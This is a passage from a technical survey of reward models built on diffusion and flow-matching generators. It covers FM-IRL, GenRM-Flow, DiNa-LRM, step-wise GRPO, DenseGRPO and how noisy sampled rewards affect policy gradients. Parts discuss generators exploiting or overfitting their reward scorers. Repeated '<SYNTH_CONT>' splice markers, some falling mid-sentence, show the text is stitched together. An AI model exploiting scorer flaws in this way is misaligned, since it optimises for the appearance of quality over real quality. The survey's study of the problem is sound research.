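| Maze2d (success) | 69.0% | 77.8% | 54.2% | 87.3% |
| Hand-rotate (success) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| Fetch-pick (success) | 28.0% | 70.5% | 54.6% | 99.8% |
| Hopper (return) | 2,922 | 3,183 | 1,950 | 3,359 |
| Walker2D (return) | 1,698 | 3,123 | 2,385 | 4,164 |

FM-IRL also beat the four other methods in the comparison on every task. Its advantage over DRAIL comes partly from more consistent results across seeds. On Fetch-pick, where a robot arm must pick up a block, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was 35 points for DRAIL and 0.2 for FM-IRL.

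These results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because FM-IRL uses a different generative model from DRAIL and also adds a penalty on the student's actions. On Fetch-pick, the student did worse without the penalty. A fair test of flow matching against diffusion would add the penalty to DRAIL and use the same number of random draws for both methods.

The quality of the demonstrations also matters. Wan and colleagues trained FM-IRL on five Walker2D experts of different ability. With an expert whose return was 5,357, the student reached 4,287, about twice the flow policy's return. With an expert whose return was only 265, the student reached 99, less than half the flow policy's 218. A likelihood ratio rewards the student for resembling the expert, so it can't show which parts of a poor demonstration are worth copying.

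The reward is also temporary. When the student matches the expert, p_E / p_A equals 1 everywhere and the ideal reward is zero for every step, so a developer can't use the final reward to train another policy from scratch. Nuti and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because its base model doesn't change.

### A video generator that scores videos

*GenRM-Flow* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to human preferences. It tunes a video generator on those preferences and scores a video by how much better the tuned generator denoises it than a frozen copy of the original.

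The derivation starts from the usual goal of preference tuning, which is to maximise

E[ R(x, c) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where R is the reward for video x given prompt c. The KL term measures how far the tuned generator π has moved from the original, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies each video's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) · exp( R(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

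Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, c) = β · log( π*(x | c) / π_ref(x | c) ) + β · log Z(c)

Suppose the original generator produces two videos equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal generator produces them 73% and 27% of the time. Their log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, recovers the rewards.

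Everything up to this point is exact. The approximation enters because nobody can cheaply compute the probability of a whole video. Fu and colleagues replace each log-likelihood with the negative of the generator's flow-matching error L, which supplies only a bound. Leaving out the prompt's constant, the reward becomes

r̂(x, c) = β · E[ L_ref(x) − L_tuned(x) ]

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the same substitution for diffusion models in general and notes that language models don't need it because their log ratio is easy to compute.

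The tuning loss gives the formula more support than the bound does. Fu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which in this setting minimises

−log σ( β · [ (L_ref − L_tuned)(winner) − (L_ref − L_tuned)(loser) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the difference in errors as the score, so training fits that difference to the raters' choices whether or not the two bounds are tight. For the same reason, GenRM-Flow handles split votes as any other Bradley-Terry model does. *Linear-DPO* (2026) gives the equivalent comparison for image diffusion models.

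For the experiments, ten video generators produced 48,757 videos from 7,170 prompts. Forty trained annotators compared videos by the quality of their motion, looking for twisted limbs, objects passing through each other and similar faults. This gave 84,597 pairs, of which 4,800 formed the test set. There were two baselines. VideoAlign uses a vision-language model to score finished videos, and PAVRM adds a scoring head to a video generator's features.

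| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy in the noisiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 78.26% | not applicable |
| PAVRM, 1.3 billion parameters | 76.06% | 71.25% |
| GenRM-Flow, 1.3 billion | 86.79% | 81.00% |
| PAVRM, 14 billion | 82.64% | 78.02% |
| GenRM-Flow, 14 billion | 88.96% | 84.55% |

Accuracy on new prompts may be lower than these figures. Fu and colleagues held out random pairs for testing, and each video appears in about 3.5 pairs on average, so most test videos probably also appear in training pairs. If video A beats B and B beats C in the training pairs, a test pair of A and C is easy. All the models had this advantage, but GenRM-Flow, which trains adapters inside the generator, may have been able to memorise more than a scoring head on fixed features.

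The reward also improved generation. On VBench, a standard test for video generators, the smaller model's score for the amount of motion rose from 65.2 to 73.5, compared with 67.8 when PAVRM supplied the reward. Smoothness and consistency improved slightly. During this training, the reward model scores each finished video at several noise levels by adding fresh noise to it. The scores therefore measure the quality of the final video and can't show whether a particular generation step was a mistake.

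### One denoiser and an assumption about the expert

In *FM-IRL* the second distribution comes from the learner, and in *GenRM-Flow* from the original generator. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, argue that a denoiser of expert actions is enough by itself. They assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability

π_E(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / α ) / Z(s)

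Q, the soft Q-function, is the total future reward the expert can expect after that action, including a bonus for keeping its choices random. The number α sets how random they are. Taking the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s):

∇ₐ Q(s, a) = α · ∇ₐ log π_E(a | s)

A denoiser learns the right-hand side. Integrating it gives Q up to an unknown constant c(s), which can differ between states. The "hidden reward" therefore ranks the actions available in one state, but doesn't show how good the state is or how much of an action's value comes from immediate reward.

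The assumption amounts to using a policy that picks actions uniformly at random as the base model, so any action the expert takes often counts as valuable. If an expert grasps cups by the rim 90% of the time and by the handle 10%, the formula rates the rim higher by α · ln 9, or about 2.2α, even if the expert only uses the rim out of habit. A base model with the same habit would cancel out this difference.

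Ji and colleagues build this into a policy called EnergyFlow. Its network outputs a single number, the energy, and the system denoises actions by moving them toward lower energy. Since the denoising direction is always the gradient of one function, the loops that were a problem for Nuti and colleagues can't occur. EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on five RoboMimic manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2% for the standard Diffusion Policy. It also succeeded in every attempt on two tasks with a real robot.

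To test the reward rather than the policy, Ji and colleagues trained new agents for 200,000 steps on two of the RoboMimic tasks. The raw energy gave a dense signal, but learning soon stalled. Subtracting the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state brought performance close to that of a hand-designed reward, and adding the task's own success signal worked best. Success on one task fell from 95.3% to 72.6% when they evaluated the energy at a much higher noise level. Two simulated tasks are limited evidence that diffusion policies contain usable rewards.

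### When an unknown offset matters

The unknown constant in Nuti and colleagues' method is harmless because it is the same for every trajectory. The offset in GenRM-Flow varies with the prompt, so its rewards can only rank videos made from the same prompt, not a dog video against a city video. When Fu and colleagues used the raw rewards, training collapsed within about 250 steps, which they attribute to the rewards' scale varying widely between prompts and noise levels. Normalising the rewards among videos made from the same prompt stabilised training.

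Offsets that vary with the state are more harmful, because a robot's actions determine which states it visits. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such an offset can change the best policy in a task with several steps. Subtracting the average energy of random actions removes the unknown c(s), and leaves

( Q(s, a) − average Q of random actions in s ) / α

This quantity depends on how bad random actions are in each state. Suppose α = 1 and a random action is worse than the expert's by an average of 2 in open space and 20 beside a narrow slot. The correct action then earns 2 in open space and 20 beside the slot, so a robot might get more reward by staying at the slot than by finishing the task. The success signal rewards finishing, which may partly explain why the combination worked best. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewarding transitions between states, but their formula uses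 only the current state and action.

### Two bounds that need not cancel

Subtracting two lower bounds gives a reliable estimate of the difference in log-likelihood only if both are loose by similar amounts. Suppose a video's true log-likelihood is −100 under the expert model and −103 under the base model, a difference of 3. If the expert's bound is too low by 8 and the base model's by 2, the estimates are −108 and −105, and the estimated difference is −3. For this reason, Lee and colleagues use the link to likelihood only as motivation for their reward.

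Models that share an architecture and most of their weights may have similar gaps, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. Accuracy was 60–63% in Lee and colleagues' tests, so some useful signal remains after the subtraction. GenRM-Flow is much more accurate, but it was tested on different tasks, and its training adjusts the difference to match human choices. DRAIL also trains the difference directly.

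Matching gradients, as Nuti and colleagues do, avoids the bounds but lets errors grow with the distance between actions. Ji and colleagues prove that if the learned gradient is off by at most η everywhere, the energy gap between two actions is off by at most η times the distance between them. With η = 0.1, the gap can be wrong by up to 0.05 for actions 0.5 apart and by up to 0.5 for actions 5 apart, so comparisons between similar actions are safer.

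A developer can also estimate the ratio without a denoiser. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier to tell real images from generated ones and uses its output as the reward. They argue that a classifier working on the generator's raw output could succeed by spotting irrelevant artefacts, so they give theirs only the features from a pretrained vision model. For one image generator, this reward improved the FID from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. Denoising errors raise the same concern because they measure every detail of the raw item.

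### Behaviour far from both training sets

Even a perfect method of comparison depends on how the two models extrapolate. In the walking example, the log ratio at a speed of 10 is 8.5, although neither group of robots ever walks that fast. If the expert model slightly underestimates how much experts vary, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, the log ratio at a speed of 2 only rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but at a speed of 10 it falls from 8.5 to −9.3. The data contain almost nothing that could correct this mistake, and a policy in training may well reach such speeds.

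*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that a policy can exploit a frozen denoiser by finding states that have a low error but look nothing like the expert's. It therefore keeps training the denoiser on the learner's own behaviour, as DRAIL and FM-IRL do. If the learner starts running at 10 metres per second, those steps become examples of what the expert doesn't do, and their reward falls. Wan and colleagues still worried that an expressive discriminator would give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states, which is one reason they added the penalty on the student's actions.

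GenRM-Flow's reward model stays frozen while the generator changes, so the generator could learn to exploit it. HPSv3, a separate measure of visual quality, stayed higher during training than it did with PAVRM, so there was no sign of severe exploitation in those runs. A longer run with fresh human ratings would be a better test.

Another safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the base model. Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out that if the reward is the exact log ratio and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy reproduces the target distribution exactly. In the walking example, the reward alone keeps increasing with speed, but with this penalty the best policy walks at 2 metres per second on average, like the expert. Halving the penalty raises the average to 3 metres per second, a speed at which both models have seen fewer examples.

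## Scoring unfinished images with an image generator's own features

GenRM-Flow scores a video by comparing the denoising errors of two generators. A simpler design adds a scoring head to one generator and trains it on human preferences, like any other reward model. Because generators learn from noisy images, the model can also score unfinished images, so reinforcement learning can reward individual denoising steps.

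The best of these models predict which image people prefer almost as well as large vision-language models do, and they need less memory and computation. They return one score per input and don't model a distribution of rewards. DenseGRPO is a strong alternative that needs no diffusion reward model, because it finishes each intermediate image and scores the result with an ordinary scorer.

### One reward for every denoising step

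Reinforcement learning can treat an image generator as a policy that acts once per denoising step. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Flow-matching generators normally take these steps deterministically. Flow-GRPO, a common training method from 2025, adds noise at each step so that one prompt produces varied images.

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, describe it as a policy-gradient method without the separate value network that comparable methods train to predict future reward. It compares each output with others from the same prompt instead. If a group of images has rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of image i is

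Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R)

Four images with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then maximises, for each denoising step,

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the probability of that step under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A positive advantage makes the step more likely, but there is nothing more to gain once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. Most versions also penalise the policy for moving away from the original generator.

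Adding 10 to all four rewards, or doubling them, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore suits reward models whose scores are only comparable within a prompt. (In practice, as Lee and colleagues point out, Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of the group.)

The advantage A is the same at every step. If the best image took ten steps, all ten get an advantage of 1.41, even if one of them gave a hand a sixth finger that a later step removed. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that training can therefore reward bad steps.

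### Ordinary scorers and noisy images

The obvious remedy is to score the image after every step, but most scorers have only seen finished pictures. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, measured how badly this goes. They took 240 images, each with one correct prompt and about six altered ones, such as a prompt with the wrong colour. A scorer succeeded if it ranked the correct prompt first, which random guessing would do about 15% of the time. The columns give the noise level on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

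| Scorer | 465 | 602 | 707 | 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, without extra training | 58.4% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on noisy images | 92.2% | 85.1% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| DeFlowCritic (image generator with a scoring head) | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.8% | 91.0% |

Without extra training, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL does worse than guessing at the two highest noise levels, perhaps because it often gives several prompts the same score. Fine-tuning recovers much of the loss, so vision-language models can learn to score noisy images. But a generator starts with an advantage because it was pretrained on such images. *Through the PRISM* (2026) reports a similar advantage for video, where a scoring head on a frozen generator beat pixel-based scorers by large margins under heavy noise.

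### DiNa-LRM

LRM, an early model of this kind from 2025, reuses diffusion features to score noisy images at any stage, according to *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026). In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues aimed for a more general scorer. They built their model, DiNa-LRM, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with about 2 billion parameters.

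Like most image generators, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. DiNa-LRM adds noise to the latent and passes it through 12 of the generator's transformer blocks, together with the prompt and the noise level. A small head combines features from blocks 4, 8 and 12 into one score.

Liu and colleagues trained the head and small adapters inside the generator on about 800,000 image pairs from HPDv3, a dataset of human preferences. They added the same noise to both images in a pair. Average accuracy on four test sets was 71.5%, and it was 70.3% when they froze the generator and trained only the head, so most of the useful information was already in the pretrained features.

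DiNa-LRM adds noise even to a finished image before scoring it. Accuracy was highest at noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The default is 0.4. Training on clean images alone gave an average accuracy of only 64.9%.

### Why comparisons count for less at high noise

Suppose people prefer one of two portraits because its eyes are sharper. Under heavy noise the eyes are invisible, so a model that tries hard to fit this label will mostly learn from accidents. Liu and colleagues deal with this through the Thurstone model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that uses the bell curve. It assumes that a rater perceives each image's score plus some Gaussian error, and picks the image that seems better:

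P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(2s²) ), with s² = 2t² + 0.01

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and t is the noise level. The 0.01 term represents the ambiguity of human judgement on clean images, and the 2t² term adds uncertainty as noise hides the image. The loss is 1 − √P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice.

| Noise level t | Win probability for a score gap of 0.5 | Push on two images with equal scores |
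|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 1.99 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.18 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training separates two images that the model currently scores the same. At t = 0.8, the slope is about an eleventh of its value on clean images.

The same formula also changes the scale of the scores, so the same confidence requires a bigger gap at higher noise. On HPDv3, the average gap between preferred and rejected images grew from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8, yet the corresponding win probability fell from about 97% to 81%. Anyone who uses the scores to reward denoising steps should therefore compare only images at the same noise level.

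Tying the variance to the noise instead of fixing it raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%. The gain was larger, from 70.4% to 72.5%, when the head combined features from three noise levels. The two versions were equally accurate on HPDv3, and almost all of the improvement came from the other test sets.

The Gaussian error in this model is not a learned distribution of rewards. At a given noise level, s is the same for every image, so it can't show that raters were split over one image and agreed about another. DiNa-LRM's score varies slightly between runs because each run adds different noise, not because raters disagreed.

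### The step-wise image reward model

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, built a similar scorer specifically to reward individual steps. (*DRM* is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' language-model system with the same initials.) They also started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but removed its last three layers to match the size of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language scorer, then fine-tuned the rest. The head arranges the features as a spatial grid, applies a small convolutional network and averages the result into one score.

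Zhang and colleagues trained this model with the Bradley-Terry loss on image pairs at random noise levels. The loss has no term for the noise level, but the model can still learn to be less confident about noisy images. If it can predict only 65% of comparisons correctly at some noise level, and can't tell the easy ones from the hard ones, the loss is smallest when the two images' scores differ by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. The model has to learn this lower confidence from data, whereas DiNa-LRM's formula includes it from the start.

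Both models learn from pairwise votes, so their scores can't show whether raters were indifferent or disagreed with each other. *DiT-Reward* (2026), another scorer built on an image generator, also uses the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Accuracy against vision-language scorers

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model predicts correctly on three test sets when given finished images. The figures for the step-wise model and the smaller HPSv3 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

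| Reward model | Built on | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | CLIP, an older image-text model | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| HPSv3, 2 billion parameters | vision-language model | 57.9 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3, 7 billion | vision-language model | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| LRM | Stable Diffusion XL | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 |
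| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 |
| Step-wise image reward model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 64.1 | 82.2 | 74.0 |

The models built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 clearly beat the vision-language scorer of similar size and trail the larger one by 2 to 4 points on average. LRM, which uses an older generator, does worse than both. The step-wise model probably beats DiNa-LRM on ImageReward because its 1.4 million training examples include part of the ImageReward dataset, while DiNa-LRM learned only from HPDv3.

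Zhang and colleagues argue that a model able to generate good images must understand what makes them good. To test this, they compared a pretrained model with the same architecture trained from random weights. The pretrained model also used larger images, which exaggerates the difference. When both used 256 × 256 pixel images, the pretrained model scored 71.9% on HPDv3 after one pass through the data, and the random one scored 63.0% after three. Pretraining therefore matters a great deal, but more generative ability doesn't seem to help further. When Liu and colleagues built DiNa-LRM on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, it averaged 69.9%, compared with 71.5% with the smaller generator. They suspect that larger generators spread the relevant features over more layers.

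Accuracy is lower on noisier images. On HPDv3, the step-wise model scored 74.0% on clean images, 73.0% at noise level 500 and 65.1% at 750. Feng, Guan and colleagues (*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, 2026) tested DiNa-LRM at a noise level of 0.8 and found an average of 66.5% over four test sets. On GenAI-Bench, one of the four, it scored 58.9%, compared with 68.4% in the original tests at 0.4. Guessing gives 50%, so its margin over chance on that set fell by about half. Their own scorer, which reads a frozen generator through 32 extra tokens, averaged 68.3% at the same noise level.

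These figures are much lower than DeFlowCritic's 91% at noise level 780, but the tasks differ. An image's layout forms early in generation, so it may be possible to tell three cats from two even under heavy noise. Human preferences, however, often depend on details that appear only in the last steps.

### Rewarding each step

Step-wise GRPO applies the group comparison to single steps. The generator starts from one noisy image and samples several candidates for the next image, six by default. The reward model scores the candidates, and each one's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one candidate starts to give the hand a sixth finger, the penalty applies only to the step that produced it.

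Subtracting the mean score also rewards improvement, because all six candidates come from the same noisy image. Subtracting that image's score from each candidate's would lower all six rewards equally, and subtracting the mean would cancel the change. But the candidates differ only by one step's noise, so their scores may be close together, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any errors.

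The score is also only an approximation of how good a step is. A step is good if it leads to a better finished image from this generator, but Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model by adding noise to finished images from many generators. At high noise, the model estimates how people would rate typical images consistent with the noisy image, which may not match how this generator will complete it.

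They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and scored the resulting images with three established reward models, two of which had also supplied training rewards:

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 with GRPO | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| Step-wise image reward model with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
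| Step-wise image reward model with step-wise GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Most of the improvement in the HPSv3 score came from using the new reward model on finished images alone, which raised the score by 1.12. Rewarding each step added another 0.21.

Oddly, the generator trained on HPSv3 gets a lower HPSv3 score in the table than the one trained on the diffusion reward model, although it optimised that score directly. Its training may have stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. Feng and colleagues raised HPSv3 by 1.71 points with Flow-GRPO and the HPSv3 reward, compared with 0.76 here, though they used a different version of Stable Diffusion. The diffusion reward model's advantage over vision-language rewards is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

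Step-wise GRPO reached the same reward as standard GRPO in about 2.5 times fewer training steps and 3.5 times fewer GPU-hours. This comparison uses one reward model throughout, so it is better evidence for step-wise rewards than the final scores are.

The same reward model can also improve images without training. If the generator samples six candidates at each step and keeps the best, the HPSv3 score rises from 8.95 to 9.49, but an image takes 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9.

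### Savings in memory and computation

A vision-language scorer needs a decoded image, which it then has to process with its own encoder. A reward model that shares the generator's latent space skips both the decoding and the extra encoding. Liu and colleagues found that, for one training step at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, DiNa-LRM reduced peak memory by 51.4%, reward computation by 71.1% and optimisation-phase computation by 46.4% compared with the larger HPSv3.

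Some of the memory saving comes from DiNa-LRM's smaller size. The test also used ReFL, which sends gradients back through the scorer and, for HPSv3, the decoder. GRPO needs only the score, so DiNa-LRM would probably save less memory there.

However, the reward model works only with generators that have a compatible latent space, and other generators need their own reward models. DiNa-LRM trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also improved the Large version, whose latent space is compatible.

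### Finishing the image first

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, get step-wise rewards from an ordinary scorer. From each intermediate image, they run the generator to the end without adding any random noise, so there is exactly one finished image for each intermediate one. The scorer rates that finished image, and the reward for a step is the change in rating:

ΔRₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ

Suppose the completed image scores 20.0 before the first step and 21.5, 21.0 and 22.0 after the first, second and third steps. The gains are 1.5, −0.5 and 1.0, which add up to the total improvement of 2.0. Standard GRPO would give all three steps the same credit, even though the second made the image worse. DenseGRPO compares each step's gain with the gains at the same step in the group's other trajectories. The trajectories start that step from different images, so the score before the step has to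 be subtracted.

The rewards also exposed a problem in Flow-GRPO. Near the end of denoising, almost every step had a negative reward, because the noise added for exploration damaged the image and too few steps remained to repair it. Deng and colleagues therefore set the amount of noise separately for each step, increasing it while positive and negative rewards were balanced and reducing it otherwise.

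With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO raised the score from 21.72 to 23.31, and DenseGRPO raised it to 24.64. DenseGRPO also scored higher than Flow-GRPO on text-rendering accuracy (0.95 versus 0.92) and on GenEval, which measures whether objects are arranged correctly (0.97 versus 0.95). DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore without the new noise settings, so the step-wise rewards account for part of the gain.

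Accurate scoring depends on completing the image properly. Completing it in one large step gave worse results than Flow-GRPO. This is expected because a one-step estimate is close to a blurry average of the possible images, and scorers are trained on sharp ones. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU-hours with one-step completion, 13 with two steps and 19 with full completion, but full completion still gave the best results for the same training time.

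With ten denoising steps, full completion adds 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 generator steps per trajectory. A diffusion reward model needs only one pass for each intermediate image, roughly as much computation as one-step completion. Using one might cut the 19 hours to about 11, not counting the time needed to train the reward model. DenseGRPO is slower, but it works with any existing scorer, including those for text recognition and object counting, and never needs to score a noisy image.

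Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compare their results with DenseGRPO's, and the published scores come from different prompts and settings. A fair test would be to train a diffusion reward model to imitate PickScore on noisy images, then give both methods the same number of GPU-hours.

### Combining the two methods

DeFlowCritic, the generator-based scorer from the noise test, already combines both approaches. It is designed for noisy images and scores moderately noisy ones directly, but it first moves noisier ones to noise level 602 with a short deterministic run. On GenEval2, a harder version of GenEval, removing some noise first raised the trained generator's score from 20.4 to 21.4 and took 26% longer. Continuing to level 278 raised the score to 22.1 but took 72% longer.

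Khan and colleagues report that training with DeFlowCritic was ten times faster than standard Flow-GRPO. A fast version of Flow-GRPO that scored only finished images was equally quick, because both methods left out guidance and the penalty for moving away from the original generator. The critic's advantage over this fast version was in image quality. On GenEval2 prompts, training with the critic gave an HPSv3 score of 8.07, compared with 4.45 for the fast version, though its composition score was slightly lower (21.4 against 22.7).

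Deng and colleagues suggest that more precise, step-wise rewards also make a generator more likely to overfit by exploiting the scorer's flaws. When the reward was for object arrangement, DenseGRPO's images scored 3.83 on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, compared with 4.01 for Flow-GRPO and 4.07 before training. Scoring with diffusion features doesn't prevent overfitting. Liu and colleagues found that after long training on DiNa-LRM's rewards for finished images, the generator added unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style.

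## How much noise a sampled reward adds to policy optimisation

Sampling a reward from a diffusion model adds variance to policy optimisation, as Xu and colleagues warn in their survey, but the harm depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm only multiplies by the reward, the policy still moves in the right direction on average, and averaging several sampled rewards removes most of the extra variance. Sampling noise does more damage when the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards or keeps only the highest-scoring answer.

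### The effect on the policy gradient

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic update as a product of two things: the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely, and a number for how good the answer was. For answer y to prompt x, that gives

g = ( r(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where b is a baseline, such as the policy's average reward on that prompt. Now let the reward model return r + η instead of r. Here r is the mean of its distribution for this answer, and η is an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². The update becomes

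g̃ = g + η · ∇ log π(y | x)

For any given answer the extra term averages to zero, so the expected update is unchanged. The variance, summed over all parameters, grows to

Var(g̃) = Var(g) + E( s² · |∇ log π(y | x)|² )

Averaging N draws per answer replaces s² with s²/N, which divides the last term by N.

Suppose a policy with one parameter is equally likely to pick answer A, which has reward 1, or answer B, which has reward 0. The gradient of the log-probability is ½ for A and −½ for B. With a baseline of ½, the noise-free update is 0.25 whichever answer the policy picks. If the reward has noise with a standard deviation of 2, the update still averages 0.25, but its standard deviation is 1, so it has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging 32 reward draws per answer reduces the standard deviation to 0.18, and the update then has the wrong sign 8% of the time.

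Training also averages the updates from many answers. With a batch of 480, the standard deviation in this example would be 0.05 even with one draw per answer. A larger batch reduces both the ordinary variance and the noise term, while extra draws reduce only the noise term. If the ordinary variance is ten times the noise term, removing the noise would cut the total variance by only 9%.

Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but doesn't remove the error. An answer with a lucky draw keeps its inflated score, so later updates can't average the error away.

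### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result above holds after the subtraction but not after the division, because the noise also affects the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise. In a large group, the measured variance is then the sum of the true variance and the noise variance. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in a single draw has a standard deviation of 2, the measured standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, so the signal shrinks to 1/2.24 of the size it would have without noise.

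| Draws averaged | Remaining noise | Size of the signal | Noise's share of the advantage's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 11% |

This shrinkage would act like a lower learning rate if every prompt had the same noise and the same true spread, but prompts differ. Suppose the noise is 0.2 everywhere, and the true spread of the answers is 1 for one prompt and 0.05 for another. After the division, the noise in the advantages is 0.20 for the first prompt and 0.97 for the second. The second prompt therefore contributes nearly five times as much noise, even though there is almost nothing to learn from it.

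*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance of rewards between answers, so cutting the variance between answers to a quarter quadruples the bound, other things being equal.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which restores the harmless case. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the division stabilises training by stopping prompts with widely varying rewards from dominating. That is a good reason to keep it when the spread reflects real differences in quality, but a weaker one when much of the spread comes from the reward model's sampler. The same nonlinearity arises in a different problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which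 derives how far the reward model's weights must change before an advantage switches sign. The formula is exact for Dr. GRPO but only approximate for GRPO.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using 10,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where answers were scored only as right or wrong. These results fit the analysis, but the writing experiments used a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose errors are the same on every run. Averaging repeated scores reduces sampling noise but not those errors.

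### Picking the highest score

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers is also nonlinear, and it tends to pick answers whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose eight answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each sampled score has noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best answer is, on average, 1.42 above the mean quality. The answer with the highest single-draw score appears to be 3.18 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 0.64 above. If each score is the average of 32 draws, the chosen answer's true quality averages 1.34 above the mean, close to the maximum of 1.42.

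Answers that divide raters gain most from sampling noise. If seven answers always score 2.5 and an eighth scores 0 or 4 with equal probability, the eighth has the lowest mean but wins half the time when each reward is sampled once. Averaging 32 draws per answer reduces this to about 5%. A developer trying to avoid answers that half the users hate would therefore end up favouring them by sampling one reward per answer and keeping the highest-scoring answer. The same problem affects training methods that imitate only the top-scoring answer.

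### DRM's accuracy by number of draws

Wang and colleagues measured how much averaging sampled rewards improves accuracy on RewardBench v2. DRM-Multi's accuracy rose from 56.5% with one draw to 65.6% with 32. DRM-Pref's rose only from 64.4% to 65.7%, so a single draw from it is already good enough for most rankings.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible cause is DRM-Pref's Bradley-Terry term, which widens the gap between better and worse answers and favours narrow distributions. DRM-Multi has no such term, and its final score is an average over 19 attributes, which should cancel some noise unless the attribute scores tend to be too high or too low together.

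They also ran both trained models with ten random seeds, using 32 draws each time. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds:

| Benchmark | DRM-Multi, main result | DRM-Multi, ten seeds | DRM-Pref, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 65.6 | 65.13 ± 0.52 | 65.66 ± 0.20 |
| PPE votes | 62.5 | 62.05 ± 0.14 | 63.05 ± 0.13 |
| PPE checkable | 63.8 | 63.65 ± 0.10 | 62.45 ± 0.08 |
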